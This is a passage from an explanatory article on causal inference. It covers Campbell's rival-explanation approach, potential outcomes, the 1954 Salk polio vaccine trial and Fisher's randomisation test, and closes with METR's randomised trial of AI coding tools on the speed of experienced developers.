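# Causality as ruling out rival explanations: random assignment, study design and causal claims in machine learning

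## What a causal claim says and what it means to rule out a rival explanation

Causal inference means working out from evidence whether one thing made a difference to another, such as whether a drug shortened an illness or a new training method made a language model better at arithmetic. The evidence usually starts as a pattern. Patients who took the drug recovered sooner, or the model scored higher after the new training. Such patterns can have many explanations, and only some involve the drug or the training method.

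From the 1950s on, the American psychologist Donald Campbell and his colleagues developed the view that a causal reading of a pattern is only as good as the study design that rules out the other plausible ways the pattern could have arisen. The fullest statement of this view is the textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002). Its chapter on *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* opens with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums and tap out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst examined the performances and concluded that the horse was responding to subtle signs of when the researchers expected the tapping to start and stop. Pfungst had found a rival explanation, meaning another account that would explain the same observed result if the original claim were false. A sum whose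 answer nobody present knew would have separated the two accounts, whereas more correct answers to the usual sums would not, since both accounts predict them.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

A causal claim is a claim that an outcome would have been different if one named thing had been different. A complete claim includes the units (the people, tasks, training runs or prompts that receive the treatment), the treatment, the control it is compared with, and the outcome. "This coding assistant helps" leaves out the units and the control, and is vague about the outcome. A complete version would be "Professional programmers fix bugs in fewer minutes with this assistant than with their usual editor alone", which is specific enough to be shown false.

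People tend to state the effect of a cause without saying what the cause is being compared with. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and thought that general discussions of causation paid this too little attention. Suppose a lab gives a model extra training on legal cases, and it then scores six points higher on a law exam than the original model. It might score only one point higher than a copy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary web text. Both differences are effects, but only the one-point difference separates the effect of the legal cases from the effect of extra training in general.

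Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a unit would have with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome it would have without it. These are the unit's potential outcomes, and the effect on that unit is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). *Problem of causal inference*, a text on Stef van Buuren's website, gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one more year with a new surgery. If the surgery counts as the treatment, Y(1) is 1, Y(0) is 4, and the effect is a loss of three years. If her doctors choose the standard treatment, they will observe Y(0) but never Y(1).

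Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so the effect can't be observed either. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. West and Thoemmes give a classroom example in *Campbell's and Rubin's Perspectives on Causal Inference* (2010). A researcher cannot teach a pupil mathematics by computer, return the pupil to the starting point with all the learning erased, and then teach the same material the ordinary way.

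Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both need assumptions that nobody can fully test. One, which he called the scientific solution, uses another observation in place of the missing one. For example, anyone who flicks a light switch feels sure of knowing both outcomes for that room, with the switch on and with it off. This confidence assumes that the room responds the same way at slightly different times and that the first trial doesn't affect the second. It would be misplaced if the light had already been going on and off by itself.

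These assumptions aren't believable for a schoolchild, but they are fairly believable for a language model with fixed weights (the numbers learned in training), no memory between conversations and no randomness in its output. A researcher can run a prompt, change one word and run it again, which is about as close as anyone gets to seeing both Y(1) and Y(0) for a single unit. This is an advantage over medicine and education, but only for claims about the model, because a programmer who uses it can't be returned to their earlier state.

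Holland's statistical solution gives up on the single unit and aims at an average. Write E for the average over a population. The average effect is then

T = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

and units that got the treatment carry information about the first term while other units carry information about the second. The trouble is that the units that got the treatment may be unusual. If the treatment adds the same amount T to every unit, Holland's algebra gives

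observed difference = T + { E[Y(0) | treatment group] − E[Y(0) | control group] }

The part in braces is selection bias, the difference in outcome that the two groups would have shown without treatment. It comes from which units the researcher compared. Suppose programmers who adopted an assistant close 12 tickets a week and the rest close 9. If the adopters would have closed 11 anyway, the assistant accounts for one ticket of the three-ticket gap and selection accounts for two. The researcher observes the 12 and the 9 but not the 11, and collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal it.

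A cause in this sense can make the difference to an outcome without being sufficient or necessary for it. Shadish and colleagues take this analysis from the philosopher J. L. Mackie and illustrate it with a match that starts a forest fire. The match made the difference on that occasion, although the fire also needed oxygen and dry leaves, and lightning could have started it instead. One can also make a causal claim without knowing the mechanism. Most children know that flicking the switch turns on the light, but few could explain why. Shadish and colleagues use "causal description" for knowing that a cause has an effect and "causal explanation" for knowing why. They hold that experiments are much better at providing causal description.

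### Probing without proving

The idea of finding a cause by elimination is old. John Stuart Mill's method of difference, from 1843, compares two instances that have every circumstance in common except one. If the phenomenon occurs in only one of them, the circumstance that differs is its cause, or an indispensable part of its cause. Holland read this as almost an exact statement of a causal effect, with Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 for the same unit. Mill's method of agreement looks instead for the one circumstance that all instances of a phenomenon share. Holland remarked that this method only rules out candidates, because if the phenomenon occurs both with and without some circumstance, that circumstance made no difference. But no two wheat fields or schoolchildren are alike in every circumstance except one, as the method of difference requires. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose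 methods first took hold in agriculture, replaced this requirement with random assignment. Chance decides which units get the treatment, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and an experimenter can calculate how likely such differences are.

Fisher assumed an experimenter with complete control over who received which treatment and when. Campbell and Stanley wrote their 1963 handbook chapter, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, for researchers in schools, who mostly lacked that control. They credited Fisher with equating groups by randomisation, but noted that an education researcher, W. A. McCall, had recommended "groups equated by chance" two years before Fisher's first book. They then examined sixteen study designs, good and bad, and asked which rival explanations each one did not rule out.

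Campbell and Stanley based the exercise on a theory of what experiments do. They assumed that science always has far more hypotheses than will turn out to fit the facts, and that experiments serve to eliminate the ones that don't. Experimental results "probe" a theory but do not "prove" it; a good theory has survived many probes, and the next may still displace it. They shared this view with the philosopher Karl Popper, who urged scientists to try to falsify their own conclusions, but they added a way to talk about degrees of support. On their account, the data confirm a theory more strongly when fewer plausible rivals can still explain them, and a causal interpretation stands when no plausible rival is left.

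A researcher only has to rule out plausible rival explanations, because the number of possible ones is endless. Campbell's rule, as West and Thoemmes quote it, was to regard an interpretation as "innocent until judged guilty for plausible reasons", and he left it to other scientists to supply those reasons. The standing of a causal claim therefore depends partly on what a field finds believable at the time, as Shadish and colleagues admit. Their example is stomach ulcers. Doctors long blamed stress and excess acid, and few took an infection seriously because they assumed that nothing could live in stomach acid. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found bacteria there, and by 1994 an expert conference of the US National Institutes of Health had concluded that those bacteria were the major cause of most peptic ulcers.

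Evidence can also build up across imperfect studies. If a treatment seems to work in five studies, each with a different flaw, a sceptic needs five explanations for the results, while a real treatment effect would explain them all. Campbell and Stanley count this in favour of the treatment, though they concede that preferring one explanation to five rests on an assumption about the world that is often wrong in particular cases. The argument doesn't apply if all five studies have the same flaw, because that flaw could explain every result.

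### The usual rivals

Much of the view's practical value comes from Campbell and Stanley's list of the rival explanations that had most often undermined earlier researchers' conclusions. They called these threats to internal validity, which is how well a study supports the claim that the treatment caused the observed difference. The right-hand column below gives an invented machine learning example of each.

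| Rival explanation | Where the difference really comes from | How it could arise in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| History | Some other event between the two measurements | A firm introduces a coding assistant and a faster build system in the same month |
| Maturation | Change that time alone would have brought | A team adds new data halfway through a training run, and the model goes on improving as it would have on the old data |
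| Testing | The first measurement | An agent that keeps notes between sessions meets the same test tasks twice |
| Instrumentation | A change in the measuring device or the scorers | Engineers rewrite the script that extracts a model's answers between two evaluations |
| Regression to the mean | The choice of units with extreme scores | After a fix that does nothing, a lab retests only the tasks on which the model had done worst |
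| Selection | Differences between the groups before the treatment | The programmers who choose to use an assistant were already the fastest |
| Attrition | Units that drop out of one group more than the other | Runs with a new training method crash more often, and the team averages only the runs that finish |

Some rival explanations have larger effects than one might expect. In a 1940 classroom study, France fell while students were reading Nazi propaganda, and Campbell and Stanley thought the fall of France was more likely than the propaganda to have changed the students' attitudes. People new to intelligence tests can gain an average of three to five IQ points just by taking the test a second time.

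Regression to the mean is the rival explanation that even trained researchers miss. Campbell and Stanley illustrate it with made-up scores from two tests. Nothing changes between the tests, the average is 10, and the correlation between pupils' first and second scores is 0.5. Pupils who scored 7 on the first test average 8.5 on the second, halfway back to the average, because a very low score usually reflects some bad luck that is unlikely to recur. A teacher who had given those pupils special lessons between the tests might credit the lessons for the gain. But in the same data, pupils who scored 7 on the second test had averaged 8.5 on the first, as if the lessons had done harm.

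The list of threats has since grown. Campbell started in 1957 with twelve threats of all kinds, and the 2002 textbook has 37, according to The Incidental Economist's *Methods*, a blog post on kinds of validity. A list that long is easy to apply mechanically, so the textbook offers three questions to ask about each threat: how would it apply in this case, is there evidence that it is plausible and not just possible, and would it push the result in the direction that the study found? The textbook's example is a US nutrition programme for low-income pregnant women. Suppose a study finds better pregnancy outcomes among women in the programme than among women who did not qualify for it. Women who qualify probably also get food stamps, because the eligibility rules are similar, and food stamps would also improve nutrition. This rival explanation passes all three tests, so the study has a problem.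 If food stamps were likely to make pregnancy outcomes worse, they could not explain the improvement.

A researcher who finds a plausible rival explanation can generally either design the study so that the rival cannot operate, or measure it and adjust the results afterwards. Shadish and colleagues strongly prefer the first approach. Adjustment works only if the researcher fully understands how the rival operates and measures it perfectly, and researchers seldom do either.

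### Four kinds of validity

Internal validity is one of four questions to ask about a causal study. Campbell began with two, internal and external validity, partly because students in the 1950s had come to think that randomisation solved every problem. By 1979 he and Thomas Cook had expanded the list to four. To see how the four differ, suppose a company randomly assigns its programmers to work with or without an AI assistant for a month, and finds that those with the assistant close more tickets.

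Statistical conclusion validity is how well the data support the claim that treatment and outcome vary together. The gap might be noise, particularly if the company looked at many outcomes and reported the best one. At the conventional 5 per cent threshold, a researcher who tests twenty effects that do not exist has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive. With fifty tests, the chance is about 92 per cent.

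Internal validity concerns whether the assistant caused the gap. Campbell once proposed renaming it "local molar causal validity", which never caught on but helps explain the concept. "Local" means that the claim covers only these programmers in this month. "Molar" means that the experiment tests the treatment as a whole package, which includes the assistant's suggestions, the training session that came with it, and perhaps the programmers' enjoyment of a new tool.

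Construct validity is how well the treatment and the measure represent what the claim names. If the company announces that AI raises productivity, someone should ask whether closed tickets measure productivity and whether the suggestions or the training session caused the increase. External validity is how well the finding holds for other units, settings, treatments and outcomes, such as programmers at a hospital or next year's assistant. Random sampling, in which chance decides which units of a population enter a study, helps with generalizing to other units. It differs from random assignment, and a study can use either one without the other.

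Shadish and colleagues argue that validity is a property of inferences, not designs. A randomised trial can still support a poor inference if half of one group drops out. Strengthening one of the four kinds of validity can also weaken another. For example, a company that holds every detail of the work constant gets a cleaner comparison but learns less about ordinary offices.

### Four causal claims in machine learning

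Machine learning researchers make at least four kinds of causal claim, often in the same words. The kinds need different study designs because their units differ.

Some causal claims are about a system's effect on what people achieve. The units are people or the tasks they work on, and causal inference is hard for all the same reasons as in education. People choose their tools, improve with practice, know which condition they are in and sometimes drop out. The same person can't do a task for the first time both with and without the system, so the evidence has to be an average over many units, preferably with the system assigned at random.

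Other claims are about training, for example that some choice of data, reward or method changes the resulting model. The unit is then a training run. A team can start two runs from the same random starting point and vary one thing. But two runs that differ only in their starting point can end with different scores, so the design needs several runs per condition, though large runs are expensive. It also needs a control that matches the treatment in everything except the ingredient named in the claim. Medical trials use a placebo for this purpose because patients can improve from knowing they are receiving treatment. In machine learning, the control might be a run with equally long training on irrelevant data.

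A third kind of claim is that part of a trained model's input, or one of its internal components, changes its output. The unit is a prompt, which the researcher can run with and without the change. To test a component, researchers often use ablation, which means removing or disabling it and measuring what changes. Selection bias hardly arises, because each prompt serves as its own control. The rival explanations that matter concern what else the edit changed. Replacing a word may also replace a common word with a rare one. Disabling a component may leave the rest of the network with signals unlike any in its training, which would make the output worse whatever the component did. The design therefore needs comparison edits that substitute other equally rare words or disable other components in the same way.

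Finally, a paper may claim that a feature causes an outcome in the world. Here a feature is a property of the data given to a model, such as a diagnosis, not a pattern inside the network. Imagine a model that predicts hospital admissions from patient records and relies heavily on whether the patient uses a walking stick. If deleting that entry from the record makes the prediction fall, that is good evidence about the model but no evidence that sticks put people in hospital. Frail people are more likely both to use sticks and to be admitted, so frailty is a confounder, something that affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome. The units of this claim are patients, so the study has to compare patients with and without sticks who would otherwise have been equally likely to be admitted. Experiments on the model cannot provide that comparison.

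## The 1954 polio vaccine trial: what random assignment rules out

In the spring of 1954, health workers across the United States began injecting schoolchildren with a polio vaccine that Jonas Salk had developed at the University of Pittsburgh. Most polio infections go unnoticed, but a small share cause paralysis or death. Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Advisers to the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity behind the research, were satisfied that the vaccine was safe and raised children's antibody levels, but nobody yet knew whether it prevented the disease. The trial to find out covered about 1.8 million children and ran two study designs side by side, only one of which used random assignment.

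### The two designs

The simplest test would have been to hand out the vaccine and see whether polio became rarer. Meier explains in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* why this would have failed. Polio came in waves, and between 1931 and 1932 the number of reported cases fell by more than two-thirds without any vaccine. A useless vaccine introduced then would have appeared to work. Polio was also rare, at about 50 cases per 100,000 people a year. If a vaccine halved that rate, a trial with 40,000 children in each group would find about 20 cases against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

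The Foundation's first plan was to offer the vaccine to second-graders and compare those who took it with all the first- and third-graders in the same schools. Any local epidemic would then reach both groups. Several health departments objected that the vaccinated children would all be volunteers while the comparison children would not, and that doctors would know which children had received the vaccine. They refused to take part unless the trial used random assignment and a placebo, an injection that looked like the vaccine but had no active ingredient.

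The Foundation ended up running both designs, each in roughly half the areas. In the "placebo areas", parents of children in all three grades could volunteer them, knowing that half would get the vaccine and half the placebo. The "observed areas" followed the original plan. Thomas Francis led the evaluation at the University of Michigan, and Francis (1955), in *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial*, gives these results:

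| Areas | Group | Children | Polio cases | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Volunteers, vaccine | 200,745 | 57 | 28 |
| Placebo | Volunteers, placebo | 201,229 | 142 | 71 |
| Placebo | Not inoculated | 338,778 | 157 | 46 |
| Observed | Second grade, vaccine | 221,998 | 56 | 25 |
| Observed | First and third grades | 725,173 | 391 | 54 |
| Observed | Second grade, not inoculated | 123,605 | 54 | 44 |

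Most of the "not inoculated" children in the placebo areas were children whose parents refused consent, and textbooks often describe the whole group this way. But about one in six belonged to another category, such as children who missed the first clinic, had no record of their parents' decision, or received only one or two of the three placebo injections.

### Selection bias in the polio figures

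Among the volunteers in the placebo areas, the vaccine group had 43 fewer cases per 100,000 than the placebo group, a reduction of 60 per cent. If there had been no placebo group and a researcher had compared the vaccinated children with the children who were not inoculated, the difference would have been 18 cases per 100,000 (28 compared with 46), less than half as large.

The selection-bias formula in the previous section assumed that the treatment changes every unit's outcome by the same amount. A more general version doesn't need that assumption. Let D = 1 stand for the vaccinated volunteers and D = 0 for the children who were not inoculated. Then

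observed difference = E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]

Subtracting and adding E[Y(0) | D=1], the rate that the vaccinated children would have had without the vaccine, gives

observed difference = { E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=1] } + { E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] }

The first pair of braces holds the effect on the treated, meaning the average effect on the units that actually got the treatment. The second pair holds the selection bias. Nobody can observe E[Y(0) | D=1], but the placebo group consisted of volunteers too, and only chance had separated them from the vaccinated children, so their rate of 71 is a good estimate of it. With the trial's figures, the formula becomes

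28 − 46 = (28 − 71) + (71 − 46)

−18 = −43 + 25

The vaccine prevented 43 cases per 100,000 among the children who got it. Comparing them with children who were not inoculated would have missed 25 of those cases, because the volunteers were more likely than those children to get polio without the vaccine.

Selection bias can also reverse the apparent sign of an effect. In *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, Cunningham imagines a perfect doctor who knows how long each of ten patients would live with and without a ventilator, and puts a patient on one only if it would help. The five patients on ventilators gain an average of 4.4 years. Without ventilators, they would have lived an average of 4.8 years less than the other five, so the observed difference in average survival between the groups is 4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4 years. A researcher with only the survival records would conclude that ventilators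 shorten lives, and the records would become more misleading as the doctor's choices improved.

Children whose parents volunteered them were at greater risk because these parents tended to be better educated and better off, and polio affected such families most. Meier's explanation is that where hygiene was poor, the virus was so common that almost every baby was exposed while still protected by the mother's antibodies, and became immune without falling ill. Children in cleaner homes were more likely to be first exposed at school age, without that protection. Francis thought earlier antibody studies suggested this difference between families, but Meier doubted that anyone could have been sure of its direction beforehand. A researcher who assumed that richer children would be healthier, as they are with many diseases, would have adjusted the result in the wrong direction.

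A rival explanation for the gap of 25 is that the placebo injections might have raised the placebo group's rate to 71. Before the trial, some people had worried that any injection might provoke paralysis in a child who was already infected. Francis looked for signs of this, such as extra cases soon after the injections or paralysis near the injected spot, and found none. The rates in the observed areas also count against this explanation. The first- and third-graders there had no injections, yet their rate was 54, compared with 44 for the second-graders who were not inoculated.

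The planned comparison in the observed areas, 25 − 54 = −29, came fairly close to the right answer. The first- and third-graders included both children whose parents would have volunteered them and children whose parents would not have, so the selection bias should be smaller than in a comparison with non-volunteers alone. About 65 per cent of second-graders in these areas had at least one injection. If the same proportion of the other two grades would have volunteered, and polio was equally common in all three grades, then the would-be volunteers among the first- and third-graders must have had a rate of about 59 to bring the average up to 54. By this rough estimate, the −29 combines an effect of −34 and a selection bias of +5.

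But this calculation depends on assumptions about families and grades that nobody could have checked from the observed areas alone. Meier thought the results from those areas would have left considerable doubt on their own, and Francis wrote that they would have been harder to interpret if they had not followed the same trend as the results from the placebo areas.

### Placebo and blinding

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, but it can't keep them alike if people then treat them differently. Parents who knew their child had been vaccinated might have stopped worrying about crowded swimming pools. Most polio cases were not clear-cut, since many illnesses cause fever and weakness. A doctor who knew that a feverish child had been vaccinated might have leaned towards another diagnosis, which would have made the vaccine seem to work even if it did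 nothing.

The trial used the placebo and blinding to prevent this. Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, and a double-blind trial does this for both the participants and those who judge the outcomes. Each vial carried only a code number, and the evaluation centre held the key. When a local doctor reported a possible case, a physical therapist examined the child's muscles 10 to 20 days later and again after 50 to 70 days, while a laboratory looked for the virus. Specialists classified the case before anyone looked up what the child had received. Meier insists that the precaution had nothing to do with dishonesty. In studies of pain after surgery, even highly qualified investigators could not judge pain relief impartially when they knew which drug a patient had taken.

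The reported cases that turned out not to be polio, or to be doubtful, suggest that the blinding worked. A polio vaccine should have no effect on other illnesses, so if doctors had been less willing to report vaccinated children, the vaccine group should have had fewer of these cases. It had 25, and the placebo group had 20.

Blinding works better with random assignment. If health workers had simply alternated between vaccine and placebo, anyone who discovered what one child had received could have worked out the rest. The medical statistician Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, argues that a random order of treatments is harder to guess than any other. He cites Ronald Fisher's warning against choosing haphazardly instead of by a real chance process. If an experimenter on the radio thinks of the queen of diamonds and asks thousands of listeners to guess the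 card, more than one in 52 will be right even without telepathy, because people guess red cards more often than black ones.

### Why the expected selection bias is zero

Random assignment removes selection bias only on average, over all the ways in which chance could have divided the children. To see why, take N children and let chance pick n of them for the vaccine. Each child has some fixed outcome without the vaccine, Y(0), which is 1 if the child would get polio and 0 if not. Every child has the same probability, n/N, of joining the vaccine group. The average Y(0) in that group is the sum over its members divided by n, so its expected value is

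(1/n) × Σ (n/N) × Y(0) = (1/N) × Σ Y(0)

where the sum runs over all N children. The right-hand side is just the average for everyone. The same steps for the placebo group, with N − n in place of n, give the same answer. The expected difference in Y(0) between the groups, which is the expected selection bias, is therefore zero.

This argument holds whatever makes a child likely to get polio. Family income, earlier infections and causes nobody has thought of affect Y(0), but they don't affect the draw. The same argument applies to Y(1), so the children who get the vaccine benefit from it, on average, as much as the others would have. The expected difference between the groups is therefore the average effect on all the volunteers, which makes the observed difference an unbiased estimate of that effect.

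An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in a particular trial. Cunningham invents an example of eight people who score 10, 5, 16, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10 on a measure of well-being. Suppose a researcher randomly picks four of them for a therapy that does nothing. If the draw picks the people who score 16, 10, 10 and 8, the therapy group will average 11 and the others 5, a difference of 6 that comes entirely from selection. An equally likely draw picks the other four and gives a difference of −6. Every possible draw has an opposite like this, so the differences average to zero across all draws. But the researcher makes only one draw and needs to know how far off its estimate could be.

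### Fisher's randomisation test

Fisher used the random assignment itself to calculate the size of the possible error. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint of a chapter from the 1930s, describes a woman who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four each way, and presents them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each and has to say which four had the milk first.

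There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four cups one after another. Each set of four turns up in 24 different orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 different sets. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of picking the right set is 1/70, or about 1.4 per cent. Getting three of the four right would be much less impressive. Of the 70 sets, 16 have exactly three right and one has all four, so her chance of doing at least that well by guessing is 17/70, or about 24 per cent.

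The cups will also differ in ways the experimenter can't control, such as thickness, the strength of the tea and how much it has cooled. Fisher thought that trying to make them all alike was hopeless and unnecessary. Suppose these differences completely determine the woman's choice, so she is certain to pick the four thickest cups. If chance decided which four cups got the milk first, the probability that those are the four thickest is still exactly 1/70.

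The same reasoning works for any outcome. In Cunningham's example, the four people who had the therapy scored 10, 5, 16 and 3, an average of 8.5, while the other four averaged 7.5. To test whether the difference of 1 could be luck, a researcher can assume that the therapy made no difference to anyone. Each person would then have scored the same in either group, so all the missing potential outcomes are known. The researcher can calculate the difference in averages for each of the 70 ways of choosing four people out of eight. In 60 of them, the difference is at least 1 in either direction, so the result is no evidence that the therapy works. If the four top scorers had been the ones in therapy, the difference would have been 6. Only one of the 70 allocations favours the therapy by that much, so the probability of such a result is 1/70.

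The same logic applies to the polio trial, although nobody could list every way of dividing its 400,000 children. Of the volunteers who had all three injections, 199 got polio. If the vaccine did nothing, those 199 children would have fallen ill whichever injection they got, and chance alone would have decided which group each was in. Since the groups were almost the same size, this is like tossing a coin 199 times. The vaccine group should have had about 99 of the cases, give or take about 7. It had 57, about six standard deviations fewer. If the vaccine did nothing, the probability of a shortfall that large would be around one in a billion.

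### The dispute over balance

Some philosophers, the best known being Peter Urbach and John Worrall, think that random assignment achieves less than its supporters believe. Worrall, quoted in *Randomization, ratios and rationality* (Senn, 2012), argues that any one confounder may have only a small chance of being unbalanced between the groups, but there are indefinitely many possible confounders, so the chance that at least one is unbalanced may be high. His arithmetic is right, for the same reason that a researcher who tests fifty non-existent effects will probably get at least one false positive.

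Senn accepts that the groups in a real trial will almost certainly be unbalanced, but denies that this makes the result invalid, because the usual calculation of error already allows for imbalance. The calculation would be wrong if the groups were perfectly balanced. He illustrates this in *Indefinite irrelevance* (2013) with a trial in which each patient took both treatments at different times, so differences between patients could not affect the comparison. An analyst who used the standard method for two separate groups would get too wide a margin of error, because that method allows for chance differences between the groups, and this trial had none.

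The number of confounders also matters less than it seems. In *A brief note regarding randomization*, Senn points out that the outcome limits their combined effect. However many things influence whether a child gets polio, together they can only determine whether the child gets it or not. If the vaccine did nothing, all the confounders, known and unknown, would together determine which 199 children fell ill, so the coin-tossing calculation accounts for them all at once. Worrall is right that a randomised trial can mislead through bad luck, but the calculation gives the probability of luck that bad.

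Random assignment doesn't justify ignoring a confounder that researchers have measured. Senn explains why with a game in which someone rolls a red die and then a black die, and a statistician has to give the probability that they add up to 10. Before either roll, it is 3/36, or 1/12. If the red die has landed but is still hidden, the right answer is still 1/12, even though the red die now has a definite value. Once the statistician sees it, the answer becomes 0 if it shows 3 or less and 1/6 otherwise. In the same way, if more of the patients in one arm of an asthma trial are already taking steroids, the researchers should compare users with users and non-users with non-users, and then combine the results. Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, concludes that each side of the dispute is partly right, because randomisation deals with the confounders researchers haven't observed,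 but they still have to account for the ones they have.

Urbach and Worrall prefer to match the groups deliberately on the factors known to matter. Senn replies that this is rarely possible in medicine, because patients arrive one at a time and some finish a trial before others have joined. This objection applies less to the polio trial, where the researchers could have listed the children in advance. But they could have matched the children only on factors they knew about and had measured, and a child's earlier unnoticed infections would have been hard to detect.

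The critics have a stronger point about unbiasedness. In *Causal Discovery, Randomization and Individualized Treatment*, Genin notes that other designs can also give unbiased estimates. If doctors choose treatments using only facts they record, for example, a researcher can adjust for those facts. Genin thinks the case for randomising has to rest on precision instead, and cites a 1981 theorem by Wu showing that full randomisation minimises the worst-case error when researchers have no information that distinguishes one patient from another. This is a more modest defence than saying that randomisation balances everything, but it is easier to support. It also fits the polio trial, where researchers could have faced a worst case that nobody had foreseen, such as hidden immunity in poorer families.

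### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment protects a comparison only if the units stay in it and receive the treatment they were assigned. In the polio trial, 8,484 children started the vaccine and 8,577 started the placebo without completing the three injections. That is about 4 per cent of each group, so there is no sign that the vaccine itself made children drop out, which could have reintroduced selection bias. A common safeguard is to compare everyone by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they completed it. Including the children who did not finish the vaccine leaves that group's polio rate at 28 per 100,000. Francis does not report separately how many of the children who did not finish the placebo got polio, but even if none of them did, including them would lower the placebo group's rate only from 71 to 68.

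The formulas also assume that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another unit's outcome. When it does, statisticians call it interference. Vaccines are the standard example, because a vaccinated child may not pass the virus on. Cunningham gives made-up health scores for two people, Judy and Frank. If Frank isn't vaccinated, vaccination raises Judy's score from 2 to 10. If he is, she would score 8 even without it, and vaccination adds only 2. In the placebo areas, about 27 per cent of the children in the three grades had the full course of vaccine, and they went to school with the children who had the placebo. If the vaccine reduced the spread of the virus, it protected the placebo group a little as well, and the trial underestimated the benefit of vaccinating a whole town compared with vaccinating no one.

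Researchers can also be wrong about what the treatment was. Fisher imagines an experimenter who puts sugar in all the cups that had milk first. The woman could then sort the cups perfectly by sweetness, even if their order was random. In the polio trial, the placebo and blinding dealt with the most obvious differences of this kind, but some batches of the Salk vaccine produced weaker antibody responses than others. Francis linked this to the vaccine's lower effectiveness against one of the three types of polio virus, 68 per cent compared with 90 per cent or more for the other two. Meier, however, reports that the batches judged weaker protected children just as well.

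Differences between batches mattered far more after the trial. When the vaccine went on general release, a few batches contained live virus and caused serious cases of polio. Distribution stopped for several months during a review of the manufacturing process. The trial's result still held for the batches it had tested, but the batches containing live virus were a different treatment with the same name.

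The trial measured the effect only on children whose parents had volunteered them. Random assignment made the groups of volunteers comparable, but it did not make the volunteers typical of other children. That would have required random sampling, which Cook and Shadish (1994), in *Social Experiments*, describe as extremely difficult for people and settings and almost impossible for treatments, outcomes and periods of history. Estimating the effect on other children therefore requires an assumption, such as that the vaccine would have prevented the same 60 per cent of cases. It would then have prevented about 28 cases per 100,000 among the children who were not inoculated, compared with 43 among the volunteers, because fewer of the uninoculated children were going to catch polio.

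## AI coding tools: a randomised trial that developers began to opt out of

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice used random assignment to test whether AI tools save programmers a lot of time, as many programmers believe. In its first trial, experienced developers were slower with AI. In its second, so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR stopped trusting the results.

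### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Some earlier trials gave every participant the same task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues ran one with 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI cut the time they needed by about 21%. A set task makes comparison easy, but it may not resemble programmers' normal work. Other studies followed real work and counted lines of code or submitted changes. Those counts can rise just because AI writes longer code, or because programmers split their work into smaller pieces.

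Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured how long developers took to complete real tasks. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". Because the developers had defined the tasks before this assignment, AI could not change what counted as a task.

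The unit in this trial is a task, and the treatment is permission to use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were among the best available at the time. The researchers compared tasks where AI was allowed with tasks where it wasn't, whether or not the developers actually used it.

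The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

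The developers were much better at judging which tasks were difficult, and the researchers used those forecasts in their estimate. They fitted the equation

log T = α + βA + δ log F + error

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The effect of permission, as a proportion of the time, is exp(β) − 1. The adjustment mattered because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The plain ratio of average times shows a slowdown of 34%. This is the kind of measured imbalance that Senn thought researchers should account for.

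### What else could explain the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the result. Ten of these concern the experiment itself:

| Possible problem | Evidence | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers used an unfamiliar editor when AI was allowed | Those who used similar editors for all tasks still took 24% longer with AI | Unlikely |
| Developers broke the rules or ignored the AI | AI appeared in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, and was missing from 16.4% of recordings where it was allowed | Unlikely |
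| Developers left tasks unfinished | Those with no accidentally unfinished tasks still took 21% longer | Unlikely |
| Developers misreported their time | Screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from self-reports on the same tasks | Unlikely |
| The result depends on the statistical method | Four other methods gave similar results | Unlikely |
| The study led developers to overuse AI | Some said it did, but those who reported normal use also slowed down | Unclear |
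| Developers did more within each task when they had AI | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour (p = 0.16), but those who noticed their tasks growing slowed down less | Unclear |
| Developers did the no-AI tasks when they were fresher | They chose the order after assignment, though none reported doing this | Unclear |
| Keen AI users declined to take part | One participant later said they would probably refuse next time | Unclear |
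| The tasks were unusual | Developers called them standard, but shorter than average | Unclear |

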